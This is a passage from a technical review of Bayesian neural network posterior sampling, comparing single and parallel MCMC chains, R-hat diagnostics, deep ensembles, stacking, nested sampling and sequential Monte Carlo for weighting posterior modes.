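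On ionosphere, income and the largest IMDB network, by contrast, adding the other chains improved the log-likelihood by only 0.001 or 0.002. For the larger CNN on Fashion-MNIST, a single chain and a deep ensemble did equally well, and combining them helped only slightly more. Nothing improved the first IMDB network much. With fixed word embeddings and the smaller attention network, neither a single chain nor a deep ensemble helped much alone, but combining them raised the score by 0.110.

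Network size may explain the Fashion-MNIST results. The small CNN has a single convolutional filter and three hidden layers of eight units, so it may be able to represent only some features of the images, and these may differ between runs. The larger CNN can represent more of them. This explanation fits what Wiese and colleagues found in a network with three hidden units, but nobody has tested it here.

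In the table, MILE used ten chains for each CNN, with ten times the computation and ten times the draws of the single chain. A single chain run ten times as long might have narrowed the gap.

### Mini-batches and larger networks

MILE computes every gradient from the full training set, which is impractical for large datasets. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) developed a mini-batch version called SMILE in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* SMILE relies on mini-batch noise to change the chain's direction and adds no other noise. In theory this preserves the posterior in the limit of small steps, but only if the mini-batch noise is equally strong in every direction. It rarely is, so a variant called pSMILE rescales the weights using a running estimate of the noise in each gradient component. This reduces the sampling bias but does not eliminate it.

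Both versions also reject any step whose energy error is unusually large, roughly the top 2%. Unlike a Metropolis–Hastings test, this rule doesn't guarantee the right distribution, but it prevents severe failures. When Sommer and colleagues removed it from SMILE on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing.

One experiment used eight chains on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 image classifier, which has 11.2 million weights. Each chain had 5,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps. Another experiment used four chains with a vision transformer of 22 million weights on Imagenette, a small set of photographs in ten classes. The table gives log-likelihoods.

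| Method | ResNet-18, one network or chain | ResNet-18, eight | Vision transformer, four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | −0.439 | −0.303 | −0.986 |
| SGHMC | −0.387 | −0.291 | −0.784 |
| Cyclical SGLD | −0.365 | −0.258 | −0.782 |
| pSMILE | −0.355 | −0.260 | −0.771 |

On ResNet-18, cyclical SGLD, which alternates between large and small steps, matched pSMILE in log-likelihood and accuracy (91.4%). Sommer and colleagues see pSMILE as a parallel form of the same idea, in which each chain runs one cycle of exploration and sampling instead of several in succession. The two methods also showed no clear difference when each ran a single chain. This is surprising because cyclical SGLD went through four cycles and should have been able to visit several modes. Its step sizes may have been too small for it to leave the mode where it started.

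A deep ensemble of eight trained networks, without any sampling, scored better than the best single chain. It achieved 76% of pSMILE's improvement over one network, compared with 47% for one pSMILE chain. Sampling took about 10% more computation than training, so the full method needs a little over twice as much computation as the ensemble. The experiments don't show how an ensemble of 16 or 17 networks, which would use about as much computation as the full method, would have scored.

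pSMILE's lead of 0.011 over cyclical SGLD on the vision transformer depends on the step size. It scored −0.771 with a step size of 0.15, but −0.893 with 0.10 and −1.059 with 0.20, which is worse than the deep ensemble. Its accuracy of 77.3% was close to the deep ensemble's 76.9%, so sampling mainly improved the predicted probabilities.

The third large test trained nanoGPT, a small language model with 10.8 million weights, to predict the next character in a modernised version of Shakespeare. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood, so lower is better. At a step size of 0.0002, perplexity was 5.04 for one trained network, 4.78 for one pSMILE chain, 4.45 for four trained networks and 4.30 for four pSMILE chains. SGHMC did slightly better, with 4.26. But at ten times that step size, SGHMC's perplexity rose to 10.9, while pSMILE's was 4.45, so pSMILE's advantage here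 is that it is less sensitive to a poor choice of step size. Sampling took about 2.6 times as long as training.

### One trajectory against many in language models

Duffield and colleagues compared a single SGHMC chain with parallel SGHMC chains on IMDB, using a network with 2.7 million weights. The single chain ran for 60 epochs and supplied 27 draws. The parallel version pooled the final states of 15 chains that ran for 30 epochs each. It predicted slightly better but used 450 epochs in total, 7.5 times as many as the single chain.

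The difference was much larger when they fine-tuned the last attention layer of Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion weights, on science textbooks. They asked it to complete 100 scientific statements in English and the same statements in Samoan, a language the textbooks did not cover. A useful measure of epistemic uncertainty should be higher for Samoan. They tested this with AUROC, the probability that a random Samoan statement receives a higher uncertainty value than a random English one.

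Ten parallel chains scored 0.95, while a single chain scored 0.17, far below the 0.5 expected by chance, so the single chain usually assigned more epistemic uncertainty to the English statements. Its total uncertainty, which also includes the aleatoric part, still scored 0.85, so the problem was in the disagreement between its draws. Duffield and colleagues suggest that the chain stayed in one mode and collected nearly identical networks. They report no repeated runs for either sampler, so the exact figures are uncertain.

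All ten chains fine-tuned the same pretrained layer, so their differences presumably came from the sampling noise and the order of the data. If so, separate chains can disagree usefully even without separately trained starting networks.

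## Does a single chain reach networks that predict differently?

The single Llama 3 chain was short and used mini-batches, so its poor result is weak evidence about what a long, accurate chain can do. Izmailov and colleagues tested such chains using HMC and a very large amount of computation, and concluded that one chain can represent the posterior about as well as several. Their results show that a chain can reach networks with different predictions, but not that it samples each kind of network in the right proportion.

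### Three chains on 512 processors

Izmailov and colleagues divided the training data among 512 TPU chips. Each chip computed the gradient for its share, and the chips combined the results at every step, so each step used all the data. The researchers sampled the posteriors of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a CNN-LSTM (a text classifier with convolutional and recurrent layers) on the IMDB film reviews.

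They changed ResNet-20 to give it a well-defined, smooth posterior. They replaced batch normalisation because it makes the prediction for one image depend on the other images in the batch, and they replaced ReLU with Swish, a similar function without the sharp corner.

The length of each HMC trajectory was $\pi/2$ times the standard deviation of the prior. If the posterior were the same Gaussian as the prior, a trajectory of this length would be a quarter of an oscillation, so its end point would depend only on the random momentum and every iteration would give an independent draw. The real posterior is more complicated, but most individual weights varied about as much as under the prior. With a step size of $10^{-5}$, a trajectory of this length takes the 70,248 steps per draw mentioned earlier for CIFAR-10, and 24,836 for IMDB. One draw took about an hour on CIFAR-10 and 105 seconds on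 IMDB.

As on CIFAR-10, they ran three chains on IMDB, but they kept 400 draws from each instead of 240.

### How closely the chains agreed

R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted class probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images and ten classes, so R-hat was 1.1 or higher for about 9,000 of the 100,000 probabilities. R-hat was also close to 1 for most of the weights, but very large for some.

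In *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?*, a discussion on the forum for the statistical software Stan, a participant objected that an R-hat limit of 1.1 is much looser than the usual 1.01 or 1.05. The difference is smaller than it looks because Izmailov and colleagues used a version of R-hat without the square root and with a correction for the number of chains. For three chains, 1.1 on their scale is about 1.04 in the form given earlier.

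Even so, the threshold allows sizeable disagreements between chains. Suppose the networks in half the posterior give an image's true class a probability of 1 and those in the other half give it 0. If three chains of 240 draws spend 37%, 50% and 63% of their time in the first half, R-hat on this scale is 1.09. The chains pass, although their predictions for the image range from 0.37 to 0.63.

A more direct comparison is between the predictions of one CIFAR-10 chain and the average predictions of the other two. The most probable class was the same for 94.0% of test images. The total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that would have to move between classes to make two predictions equal, averaged 0.074. If all the draws were independent, random scatter would produce an average distance of at most about 0.03 for an image with two plausible classes, and it should produce less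 for the many easy test images. The larger observed distance suggests that the draws within each chain were correlated, that the chains favoured different networks, or both.

Izmailov and colleagues also varied the number of chains while holding total computation fixed. Two or three chains were only slightly better than one in accuracy and log-likelihood. In the MILE experiments, one chain did much worse than several on the small Fashion-MNIST network, but the extra chains also added computation.

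### Connected regions with different predictions

A single chain can reach networks that confidently contradict each other. Izmailov and colleagues plotted the predictions of 100 draws from one chain for eight CIFAR-10 test images. On some images, the probability of the true class was close to 1 for some draws and close to 0 for others. The agreement between the three chains therefore can't be explained by each chain having collected copies of much the same function.

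They argue that a single HMC chain is extremely unlikely to jump between isolated modes. If the chain still finds networks that predict differently, the posterior must contain connected regions that hold many different functions, and HMC must be able to move through them. This is a stronger claim than mode connectivity, which requires only that paths between solutions exist.

Izmailov and colleagues also looked at the shape of these regions. Any three weight vectors define a plane,

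$$w=a\,w_1+b\,w_2+(1-a-b)\,w_3,$$

and one can calculate the posterior density at each point on it. For ResNet-20 they took the 1st, 51st and 101st draws from one chain after warm-up. The three draws lay in what looked like three separate modes. A second plane, through one draw from each of the three chains, looked more regular and symmetric, and they took the difference as a sign that the chains had not mixed perfectly in weight space. On IMDB the two kinds of plane looked similar.

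The modes can still be connected despite the apparent gaps between them, because a plane shows only two of many directions and a path between two peaks can leave the plane. For the same reason, the pictures can't show that such a path exists. The evidence for connection is that the chain got from one peak to the other.

In a small regression problem, two chains started from different random weights gave almost identical average predictions and error bands, even far from the data. However, both chains started close to zero, because the initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.005, compared with 0.1 for the prior. Gelman and Rubin's test calls for starting points more widely spread than the posterior.

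### Does each region get its due share?

In *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, Lucius Bushnaq disputes the result. He argues that the posterior is a distribution over weights, and that simple functions correspond to exponentially more weight settings than complicated ones. A correct sampler must therefore spend more time in the large regions that hold simple functions. Agreement between predictions does not prove that the chains do this, and the large R-hat values for some weights suggest to him that they don't. He guesses that the chains jump rapidly between regions and spend too much time in small ones, whose networks generalise poorly.

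He supports this by saying that the HMC networks generalised worse than networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which he thinks should never happen with exact Bayesian averaging. But on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, HMC reached 89.6% accuracy and SGD 83.4%. HMC lost its advantage only when the test images were corrupted, for example by added noise. Averaged over all corruptions, the two methods were about equal, with HMC at 70.9% and SGD at 71.0%, and a single SGD network was better when the corruption was severe.

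A sampler can work correctly and still give poor results on corrupted images. Bayesian averaging is optimal, on average, for data that follow the assumed model, and corrupted images do not come from the same distribution as the training images. *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (Arnstad, Storvik and colleagues, 2026) discusses one explanation for images of handwritten digits. Some pixels are black in every training image, so the data provide no information about the weights attached to them, and those weights keep their wide prior distribution. Noise in these pixels then passes through essentially random weights. This would happen even with perfect posterior draws, though it may not explain the results on colour photographs.

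The mechanism that Bushnaq proposes also has a problem, because HMC's acceptance test keeps the posterior as the stationary distribution. If a chain moves rapidly among all the regions, the time it spends in each soon approaches the correct share, as in the earlier example of a chain that switches between two modes. The shares may be wrong when a chain moves too slowly.

His objection has a stronger version. A chain could move freely within one large group of regions and almost never enter another group that holds most of the posterior probability. If all three chains started in the first group, each would produce varied predictions and the chains would agree with one another, but they would all have the same error. The plateau that Baglioni and colleagues found was a similar trap. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that regions holding most of the probability can remain undiscovered, and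 R-hat cannot rule this out.

### Why the weights do not settle the dispute

Relabelled copies of a network are enough to produce a high R-hat for the weights. The earlier network with two hidden units had incoming weights of 1 and −2. Suppose one chain stays near this solution and another stays near the copy with the units swapped. If each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1 within a chain, R-hat for the first weight is about 21, even though the two chains make the same predictions.

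Others have reported the same pattern. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) explicitly accepts chains that stay in one ordering of the units and computes R-hat on the log-likelihood instead. In a regression experiment in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), the diagnostics were reasonably good for the network's outputs and weaker for its weights. Adjustments that improved the weight diagnostics did not appreciably change the predictions.

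A good R-hat for a weight can be equally uninformative. If a weight has little effect on how well the network fits the data, its posterior is almost the same as its prior, and any two chains will give similar distributions for it. This may be why most of the ResNet-20 weights had R-hats near 1.

Matthew Hoffman, a co-author of the paper, gave a more cautious reading in the Stan forum discussion. If relabelling were the only obstacle, R-hat would be bad for the weights but fine for every prediction. It was fine for almost all predictions but not every one, so he concluded that relabelling was not the only obstacle. He was not sure that anyone, including his own group, had obtained an unbiased sample from a neural network posterior. He was still surprised by how close the variation within a chain came to the variation between chains.

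Both sides therefore claim more than the evidence supports. One long HMC chain reached networks that predict differently, and three such chains gave those networks similar weights for most test images. It is still unknown whether those weights were correct.

### Small networks that fail to mix

Hoffman also expected small networks to be harder to sample than large ones, because networks with many spare weights have loss landscapes that are easier to move around in. Papamarkou and colleagues sampled small networks with two units in each hidden layer and between 9 and 29 parameters, running ten chains per method and keeping 100,000 states from each. The table gives a version of R-hat that covers all the weights at once, the average effective sample size per chain and the average accuracy of a single chain's predictions. The XOR task is a noisy version of the problem described earlier, and the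 diabetes data come from medical records.

| Task | Sampler | R-hat | Effective sample size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy XOR | Random-walk Metropolis | 1.21 | 540 | 75.9% |
| Noisy XOR | HMC | 13.87 | 25,448 | 74.8% |
| Noisy XOR | Ten linked chains | 2.29 | 4,083 | 87.6% |
| Diabetes | HMC | 1.00 | 718 | 80.4% |
| Penguin species | HMC | 1.61 | 3,127 | 100% |
| Hawk species | HMC | 1.44 | 1,838 | 98.0% |

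The penguin and hawk chains discussed earlier predicted accurately without converging. Some of them switched between mirror-image regions, which gives the weights a poor R-hat but may not change the predictions. A single good network can also be enough to classify penguins.

On noisy XOR, the failure did affect predictions. Papamarkou and colleagues compared two HMC chains on a grid of inputs. Each chain predicted about half of the labels correctly, with high uncertainty on the rest, and the two chains were correct on different parts of the grid. A user who ran only one of them could not have detected the problem from the effective sample size, which was by far the highest in the table.

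The method that links the ten chains normally runs them at different temperatures, as parallel tempering does, but Papamarkou and colleagues set every temperature to 1. In effect, ten ordinary chains exchanged weights with one another, so each sequence of draws contained states from several chains. The rise in accuracy from about 75% with single chains to 87.6% therefore probably came from combining chains whose networks predicted differently, and it took about ten times the computation.

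### Later tests of mixing

Sommer and colleagues found in 2024 that chains could differ substantially in their predictions even when the combined model was well calibrated. They ran up to 12 NUTS chains on regression problems. On the energy dataset, log-likelihood rose with both the number of chains and the number of draws per chain. On the airfoil dataset, prediction intervals were too narrow with few chains but came close to their nominal coverage as more were added. The extra chains also meant more draws and more computation, so these results do not show how a single chain with the same total computation would have performed.

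Sommer and colleagues argue that a convergence test should not penalise such differences, because the purpose of running several chains is to cover several modes. That makes sense for judging the combined model. But if each chain had converged to the full posterior, they would all give the same average prediction, so persistent differences mean that single chains had not covered the posterior.

They also found that R-hat for the weights can mislead when averaged over the whole network. The chains move more freely in the middle layers, which lowers R-hat there, so the average can suggest convergence even though the chains remain in separate modes in the first layer.

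Arnstad and colleagues obtained a more favourable result for single chains. They trained four networks on the Boston house-price data from different random initialisations, checked that the networks had reached different local modes, and started a NUTS chain at each. This is a demanding test because chains stuck in their starting modes should disagree. At both network sizes tested, 752 and 5,852 parameters, the chains converged to the same estimated noise level and the same test error. All four trained networks had underestimated the noise, and the chains moved away from those low estimates.

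The test also detected failure in another method, the Boomerang sampler, which moves along curved paths around a Gaussian approximation to the starting mode. In the larger network, its chains stayed close to where they began and settled at different noise levels.

Arnstad and colleagues checked only two summaries on one split of one dataset. Two chains can have the same average error while making mistakes on different houses. On the yacht data with the larger network, NUTS had the worst prediction error of the exact samplers, which Arnstad and colleagues suspect was because it had not converged. Their results fit Hoffman's expectation that spare weights make mixing easier, but comparing predictions for individual houses would be stronger evidence.

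### A test with a known posterior draw

More chains alone cannot settle whether the regions have the right weights, because all the chains may miss the same region. One needs a posterior draw that did not come from a chain. Simulated data provide one:

1. Draw a complete set of weights $w^*$ from the prior.
2. Use that network to generate random labels for the training inputs, following its predicted probabilities.
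3. Run a chain on these data from an unrelated random initialisation, without using $w^*$.
4. Choose a quantity such as the predicted probability of one class for one test image. Find where its value under $w^*$ ranks among the values from widely spaced draws in the chain.
5. Repeat with a new $w^*$ and new labels.

The pair $(w^*,D)$ is drawn from the joint distribution $p(w)\,p(D\mid w)$, so given the data $D$, $w^*$ is an exact draw from the posterior. If the chain also samples the posterior correctly, $w^*$ ranked among nine independent draws from the chain should take each of the ten possible ranks equally often. If the chains always miss regions that hold 30% of the probability, $w^*$ will come from those regions 30% of the time, and its predictions will tend to have extreme ranks wherever those regions predict differently. The ranks would therefore reveal an error even if every chain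 shared it. Predictions and training loss are suitable quantities to rank because relabelling the hidden units does not change them.

The obstacle is computation: at one hour per draw, a CIFAR-10 chain of 290 iterations takes about 12 days, and fifty repetitions would take about 200 days on the same 512 chips, even with three chains running at once. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) also draws the true function from a known prior, to benchmark uncertainty estimates for regression. It includes functions drawn from Bayesian neural networks, but only from small networks, because exact inference for larger ones takes too much computation.

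The posterior for simulated labels may also be easier or harder to explore than the one for real photographs. A useful further test with real labels would start long HMC chains at separately trained networks that disagree on particular images. If the chains' average predictions for those images converged to the same values, that would show that a single chain can move between the solutions that separate training runs find. It would not show whether other solutions exist that neither training nor sampling reaches.

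## Do random restarts give each mode its correct weight?

Random restarts can find separate modes without any chain having to cross between them, but they don't necessarily give each mode its correct weight. If runs can't leave the modes they reach, the fraction that ends up in each mode depends on the starting distribution rather than on the mode's share of the posterior. More restarts don't remove this error, because all the runs share the same bias.

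### How large the error can be

Suppose mode A holds 90% of the posterior probability and its networks give a class a probability of 0.2, while mode B holds 10% and its networks give 0.8. The correct model average is $0.9\times0.2+0.1\times0.8=0.26$. If restarts reach both modes equally often and never switch between them, their average converges to 0.50, an error of 0.24. With 100 restarts the standard error is 0.03, so the estimate looks precise even though its actual error is about eight times larger.

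In general, let $\pi$ be the posterior weight of A, $q$ the probability that a restart ends in A, and $f_A$ and $f_B$ the two predictions. With many restarts, the error approaches

$$(q-\pi)(f_A-f_B).$$

A single stuck chain from the same starting distribution does worse on average than the restarts. Its estimate is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, so its root-mean-square error is about 0.38, compared with 0.26 for ten restarts and 0.24 for a hundred. The single chain is closer to the truth half the time, when it lands in A, but the user can't tell when this has happened. Only a chain that switches between the modes, as in the earlier two-mode model, gets the weights right by itself.

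The objection does not apply to relabelled copies of a network. The copies make the same predictions, so $f_A=f_B$, the second factor in the formula is zero, and there is no error however unevenly the restarts fall among them. Only the total share of runs that reach any copy of a given function matters. The error is largest where distinct modes disagree most, which is also where the model average is supposed to represent uncertainty.

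### What a deep ensemble represents

Ordinary training never leaves a minimum once it has settled there, so deep ensembles have the same problem. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, worked out which distribution they sample when training follows the gradient in very small steps. If the loss has separate minima $m_1,m_2,\dots$, the trained weights follow

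$$\sum_i Q_0(\Theta_i)\,\delta_{m_i}.$$

Here $Q_0$ is the distribution of the initial weights, $\Theta_i$ is the set of starting points from which training leads to $m_i$, and $\delta_{m_i}$ puts all its probability on $m_i$. The weight of each minimum is therefore the chance of starting in its basin, regardless of its posterior mass. Wild and colleagues conclude that a deep ensemble is not a Bayesian procedure in any commonly accepted sense. The theorem assumes countably many minima, which is unrealistic for large networks, but they argue that the dependence on the initial weights remains without this assumption.

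Basin size and posterior mass may be related, since a wide basin tends to attract more starts and contain more probability. But mass also depends on depth. If two modes are equally wide but their log posteriors differ by 2.2, one has nine times the mass of the other. Spread over 50,000 training images, that is a difference of 0.00004 in the average loss, which would hardly affect where the optimiser ends up.

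The starting distribution can greatly affect an ensemble's predictions. In *Edge-preserving Bayesian neural networks via hierarchical sparsity-promoting priors*, Habscheid and Glaubitz (2026) trained ensembles of 50 networks to recover a signal with sudden jumps from 50 noisy observations. With a heavy-tailed Cauchy prior and their software's default initialisation, the ensemble captured the jumps and its members hardly differed. When they drew the initial weights from the prior instead, the average prediction oscillated strongly and became inaccurate. The data and the prior were the same, so the posterior was too. Some of the difference may come from runs that optimised poorly, but the ensemble's spread still depended on more than the posterior.

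In theory, adding Langevin noise to each training run gives each mode its correct weight. Wild and colleagues proved that the runs then converge to the posterior from any starting distribution, but their proof doesn't establish how long this takes.

The noisy ensemble and the ordinary deep ensemble each had the better average log-likelihood on four of eight regression datasets. Wild and colleagues attribute this even split to using far fewer networks than there are minima. In a one-dimensional illustration with 2,000 minima, 16 of 20 runs were alone in their minimum, and the added noise barely changed where they ended up. The minima were all identical and the starting points were uniformly distributed, so equal weights were correct. The illustration explains why the methods look alike, but it doesn't test whether either weights unequal modes correctly.

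### Weighting the modes by their evidence

The most direct remedy is to estimate how much posterior probability each mode holds. This requires the mode's evidence, the integral of likelihood times prior over its region:

$$Z_k=\int_{\text{mode }k}p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\,dw,\qquad \alpha_k=\frac{Z_k}{\sum_j Z_j}.$$

Weighting the predictions of modes A and B by $\alpha_k$ gives the correct 0.26. These weights apply to modes, so one has to group the runs by mode first. If 20 runs end in A and 80 in B, weighting each run by its mode's evidence gives A a weight of $18/(18+8)$, or 69%, instead of 90%.

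The integral is hard to estimate because small errors multiply across dimensions. A mode that is 1% wider than another in each of 1,000 directions has about 21,000 times the volume. Yallup and colleagues argue that any method that doesn't guarantee the correct ratio has almost no chance of getting it right.

The correct weights can also be extreme. Suppose 40 of 100 similar training inputs have label 1, and only two networks are available, equally likely under the prior. One gives label 1 a probability of 0.2 and the other gives it 0.8. The observed labels are $4^{20}$, or about a trillion, times more likely under the first network, so it gets almost all the posterior weight. Exact Bayesian averaging therefore predicts about 0.2, even though neither network matches the observed frequency of 0.4.

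Yao, Vehtari and Gelman (2020), in *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations*, compared ways of weighting chains on a real classification task. They trained a tanh network with 40 hidden units and about 31,000 weights on 1,000 images of the handwritten digits 1 and 2. They fixed the order of the hidden units to remove copies of each mode that differed only in that order, then ran 50 NUTS chains of 4,000 iterations each. They repeated the experiment with three ranges of starting values.

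When the starting values ranged from −50 to 50, the chains gave very different predictions. Equal weighting was the worst way to combine them, because many chains had ended up in poor regions. Two evidence-type weightings, one of them a version based on cross-validation that needs less computation, put nearly all the weight on a single chain, which sometimes wasn't the one that predicted best on test data. Relying on one chain can be reasonable, since the exact posterior can be just as concentrated. But if the estimated evidence is wrong, the user ends up with one badly chosen chain.

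With starting values between −0.001 and 0.001, all 50 chains were practically identical and the weighting made no difference. Yao and colleagues found this setting the most efficient in the experiment. The narrow starts avoided the poor regions, but because the chains started so close together, their agreement is weak evidence that they converged.

### Stacking

Yao and colleagues propose choosing the weights that predict best instead of estimating posterior mass. Their method, called stacking, works as follows.

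1. Run many chains from widely spread starting points. Check that each chain has settled within its own region, without requiring the chains to agree.
2. For each chain $k$ and training example $i$, estimate $p_k(y_i\mid y_{-i})$, the probability that the chain would give to the example if it were left out of the data. No retraining is necessary: draws that fit example $i$ especially well simply count for less.
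3. Find the non-negative weights $\alpha_k$, adding up to 1, that maximise
$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\,p_k(y_i\mid y_{-i}).$$
4. Average the chains' predictions with these weights. Add more chains until the cross-validated score levels off.

In the example with 100 labels, stacking gives the first network a weight of about two thirds. The combined prediction is then $\tfrac23\times0.2+\tfrac13\times0.8=0.4$, which matches the observed frequency. Duplicate chains don't distort this result, because a second chain in the same mode adds no new prediction. A bad chain gets a weight near zero regardless of how many restarts ended in its mode.

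However, the stacking weights are not posterior masses, even with unlimited data. As an example, Yao and colleagues fit a model with a single centre to 100 observations drawn from two groups centred at 10 and −10. The exact posterior put almost all its probability on one centre, while stacking gave that centre a weight of 0.52 and predicted much better. Stacking is therefore useful for making good predictions from a model that may be wrong, but not for finding out what the posterior itself implies, for example to compare two priors.

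On the digit network with widely spread starts, stacking beat equal weighting, both evidence-type weightings and the best single chain. Stacked chains of 1,500 iterations did better than the best chain after 4,000, even though a diagnostic showed that the leave-one-out estimates were unreliable. Finding the weights takes almost no computation once the chains have run. Yao and colleagues left larger, modern networks to future work.

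### Nested sampling

Like parallel tempering, nested sampling determines the weights while it explores. The method, which Yallup and colleagues used on their nine-parameter network, works its way inwards from the prior:

1. Draw a set of networks, called live points, from the prior.
2. Remove the live point with the lowest likelihood and record that likelihood.
3. Replace it with a new draw from the prior, restricted to networks with a higher likelihood.
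4. Repeat until what remains can add almost nothing to the evidence.

In nested sampling with 1,000 live points, each replacement shrinks the remaining prior volume by about 0.1%. Multiplying each recorded likelihood by the volume removed and summing the results gives the evidence. As the likelihood threshold rises, the allowed region splits into separate islands, one for each mode. The live points should be spread over the islands in proportion to their volume, so the algorithm can estimate each mode's evidence separately. If a mode has less than a thousandth of the remaining volume when it separates, it may contain no live points, and the algorithm can miss it without any warning.

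Yallup and colleagues ran the program PolyChord with 1,000 live points and 10,000 initial draws from the prior. The ratio of the local evidences directly gave each mode's share of the model average. *PolyStan* (Fowlie, 2025) has since connected PolyChord to the statistical software Stan.

Yallup and colleagues put the practical limit of nested sampling at about 1,000 parameters. If the data narrow each of 1,000 weights to a tenth of its prior range, the posterior occupies a fraction $10^{-1000}$ of the prior volume. Reaching it with 1,000 live points takes about 2.3 million replacements, each requiring a new draw above the current likelihood threshold. For larger models, they suggest using nested sampling on only some of the parameters.

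### Gaussian approximations as proposals

If the modes are already known, one can approximate each with a Gaussian and correct for the approximation afterwards. Egéa and colleagues analysed this approach in November 2026. Let $w_k$ be the bottom of mode $k$, $U$ the negative log posterior and $H_k$ the matrix of its second derivatives at $w_k$. The Gaussian for mode $k$ has covariance $H_k^{-1}$ and weight

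$$c_k\propto\frac{e^{-U(w_k)}}{\sqrt{\det H_k}}.$$

The numerator measures the height of the mode, and the determinant accounts for its width. The next step is to draw from the mixture of Gaussians and correct the draws with either importance sampling or independent Metropolis–Hastings. Importance sampling weights each draw by the ratio of posterior density to mixture density. Independent Metropolis–Hastings uses the draws as proposed jumps for a Markov chain, with the same acceptance test as Guidolin and colleagues but a proposal designed for the posterior.

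The simplest test had one unknown $x$ with a standard Gaussian prior and a slightly noisy observation that $x^2+x=2$. The solutions are 1 and −2. When the noise is very small, the prior gives them posterior weights of about 82% and 18%, so weighting them equally would be clearly wrong. As the noise shrank, the effective sample size of 1,000 importance draws approached 1,000.

The same pattern held for the seven-parameter network with eight modes, and the acceptance rate of Metropolis–Hastings approached 100%. But those eight modes are relabelled copies of one another, so weighting them incorrectly would not have changed the predictions.

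The method must be given every relevant mode in advance. If one is missing, almost no draws land there, but the effective sample size can still look excellent. The theory also assumes a finite number of modes that curve upwards in every direction, whereas ReLU networks with spare units have continuous sets of equally good weights. The guarantee requires the posterior's concentration, roughly the amount of data, to grow at least as fast as the cube of the number of weights. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. The largest network tested had seven parameters.

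### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo needs no list of modes. It moves a population of networks, called particles, gradually from the prior to the posterior. In the version in *Scalable Bayesian Monte Carlo*, the target is proportional to $p(D\mid w)^{\lambda}p(w)$, and $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1:

1. Draw $N$ particles from the prior.
2. Increase $\lambda$ by a small amount $\Delta$ and give each particle a weight proportional to $p(D\mid w)^{\Delta}$.
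3. Draw $N$ new particles from the old ones with probabilities proportional to their weights. This copies good particles and removes bad ones.
4. Move each particle with a few Markov chain steps that preserve the current target. Return to step 2 until $\lambda=1$.

Random restarts lack the resampling step. If 100 particles are split evenly between modes A and B, and each particle in A has nine times the weight of each particle in B, resampling leaves about 90 in A and 10 in B without any particle crossing between the modes. Multiplying together the average weight from each round also gives an estimate of the evidence.

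Several populations can run on separate machines. *Scalable Bayesian Monte Carlo* averages their predictions, weighting each by the population's estimated evidence. It shows that this weighted average, unlike a plain average, converges to the correct one as the number of populations grows, provided each population is large enough.

The same work also tested parallel Markov chains that each started from a draw from the prior and supplied one equally weighted sample. When both methods ran long enough, they performed about equally well on image and text classification, so incorrect mode weights probably did little harm on those tasks. However, both methods could have missed the same modes.

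Running sequential Monte Carlo for long enough took more than ten times as long as training one network. On a small set of handwritten digits, stopping it after about the time of one training run reduced its accuracy to 79.7%, compared with 92.3% for the trained network. Using a narrower prior centred on a trained network restored the accuracy, but the particles then explore mainly around one solution.

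In larger networks, the weights become extreme. *Investigating Batch Inference in a Sequential Monte Carlo Framework for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the resulting failure, known as particle degeneracy, in which one particle dominates the estimate. If $\tilde\omega_j$ is the share of the total weight held by particle $j$, the effective number of particles is

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_j\tilde\omega_j^2}.$$

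*Utilising Gradient-Based Proposals Within Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers* (2025), which treats only part of each network as Bayesian, resamples when the effective sample size falls below half the number of particles. Resampling evens out the weights, but it can't restore diversity if one particle already holds nearly all the weight.

Millard, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Humble your Overconfident Networks*, ran into this problem when they combined sequential Monte Carlo with mini-batch moves. As they raised $\lambda$ to 1, the effective number of particles consistently fell to one. They therefore divided the log-likelihood by the number of training examples, so a difference of 0.001 in average loss changes the relative weight of two particles by only 0.1% per update. The division keeps many particles in use but removes most of the correction for mode weights. Millard and colleagues acknowledge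 that their sampler no longer targets the true posterior.

For larger networks, Millard and colleagues also started the particles from trained weights instead of prior draws. On CIFAR-10, sequential Monte Carlo reached 91.2% accuracy, compared with 90.7% for one trained network and 93.7% for a deep ensemble of five. The ensemble also had the better log-likelihood, but its calibration error was slightly higher (0.054 against 0.050). If the sampler ran too long, predictions on validation data got worse, so they stopped it by hand. The flattened target may give too much probability to networks that fit poorly.

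Their largest tests used VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier, and they left transformers and the much larger ImageNet dataset to future work. The method therefore runs on networks of practical size, but only without the property that made it attractive for weighting modes. Sommer and colleagues likewise consider existing samplers for multimodal distributions poorly suited to neural networks, because their posteriors have so many dimensions and modes.

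### Randomised training objectives

Another approach keeps the independent training runs but gives each a slightly different objective. Habscheid and Glaubitz describe this as an alternative to ordinary deep ensembles, whose members all minimise the same loss and can end up too similar. In a randomised-MAP ensemble (MAP stands for maximum a posteriori, the point of highest posterior density), member $k$ adds fresh noise $e_k$ to the training targets and draws an anchor $a_k$ from the prior. For a regression network $G$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and prior variance $v$, it then minimises

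$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert G(w)-(y+e_k)\rVert^2+\frac{1}{2v}\lVert w-a_k\rVert^2.$$

With one weight and a single observation $y=w+\text{noise}$, the minimum is

$$w_k=\frac{v(y+e_k)+\sigma^2a_k}{v+\sigma^2}.$$

The optimum has mean $vy/(v+\sigma^2)$ and variance $v\sigma^2/(v+\sigma^2)$, which are exactly the posterior mean and variance. Each optimisation therefore produces an independent posterior draw without a Markov chain. The same holds for any linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior.

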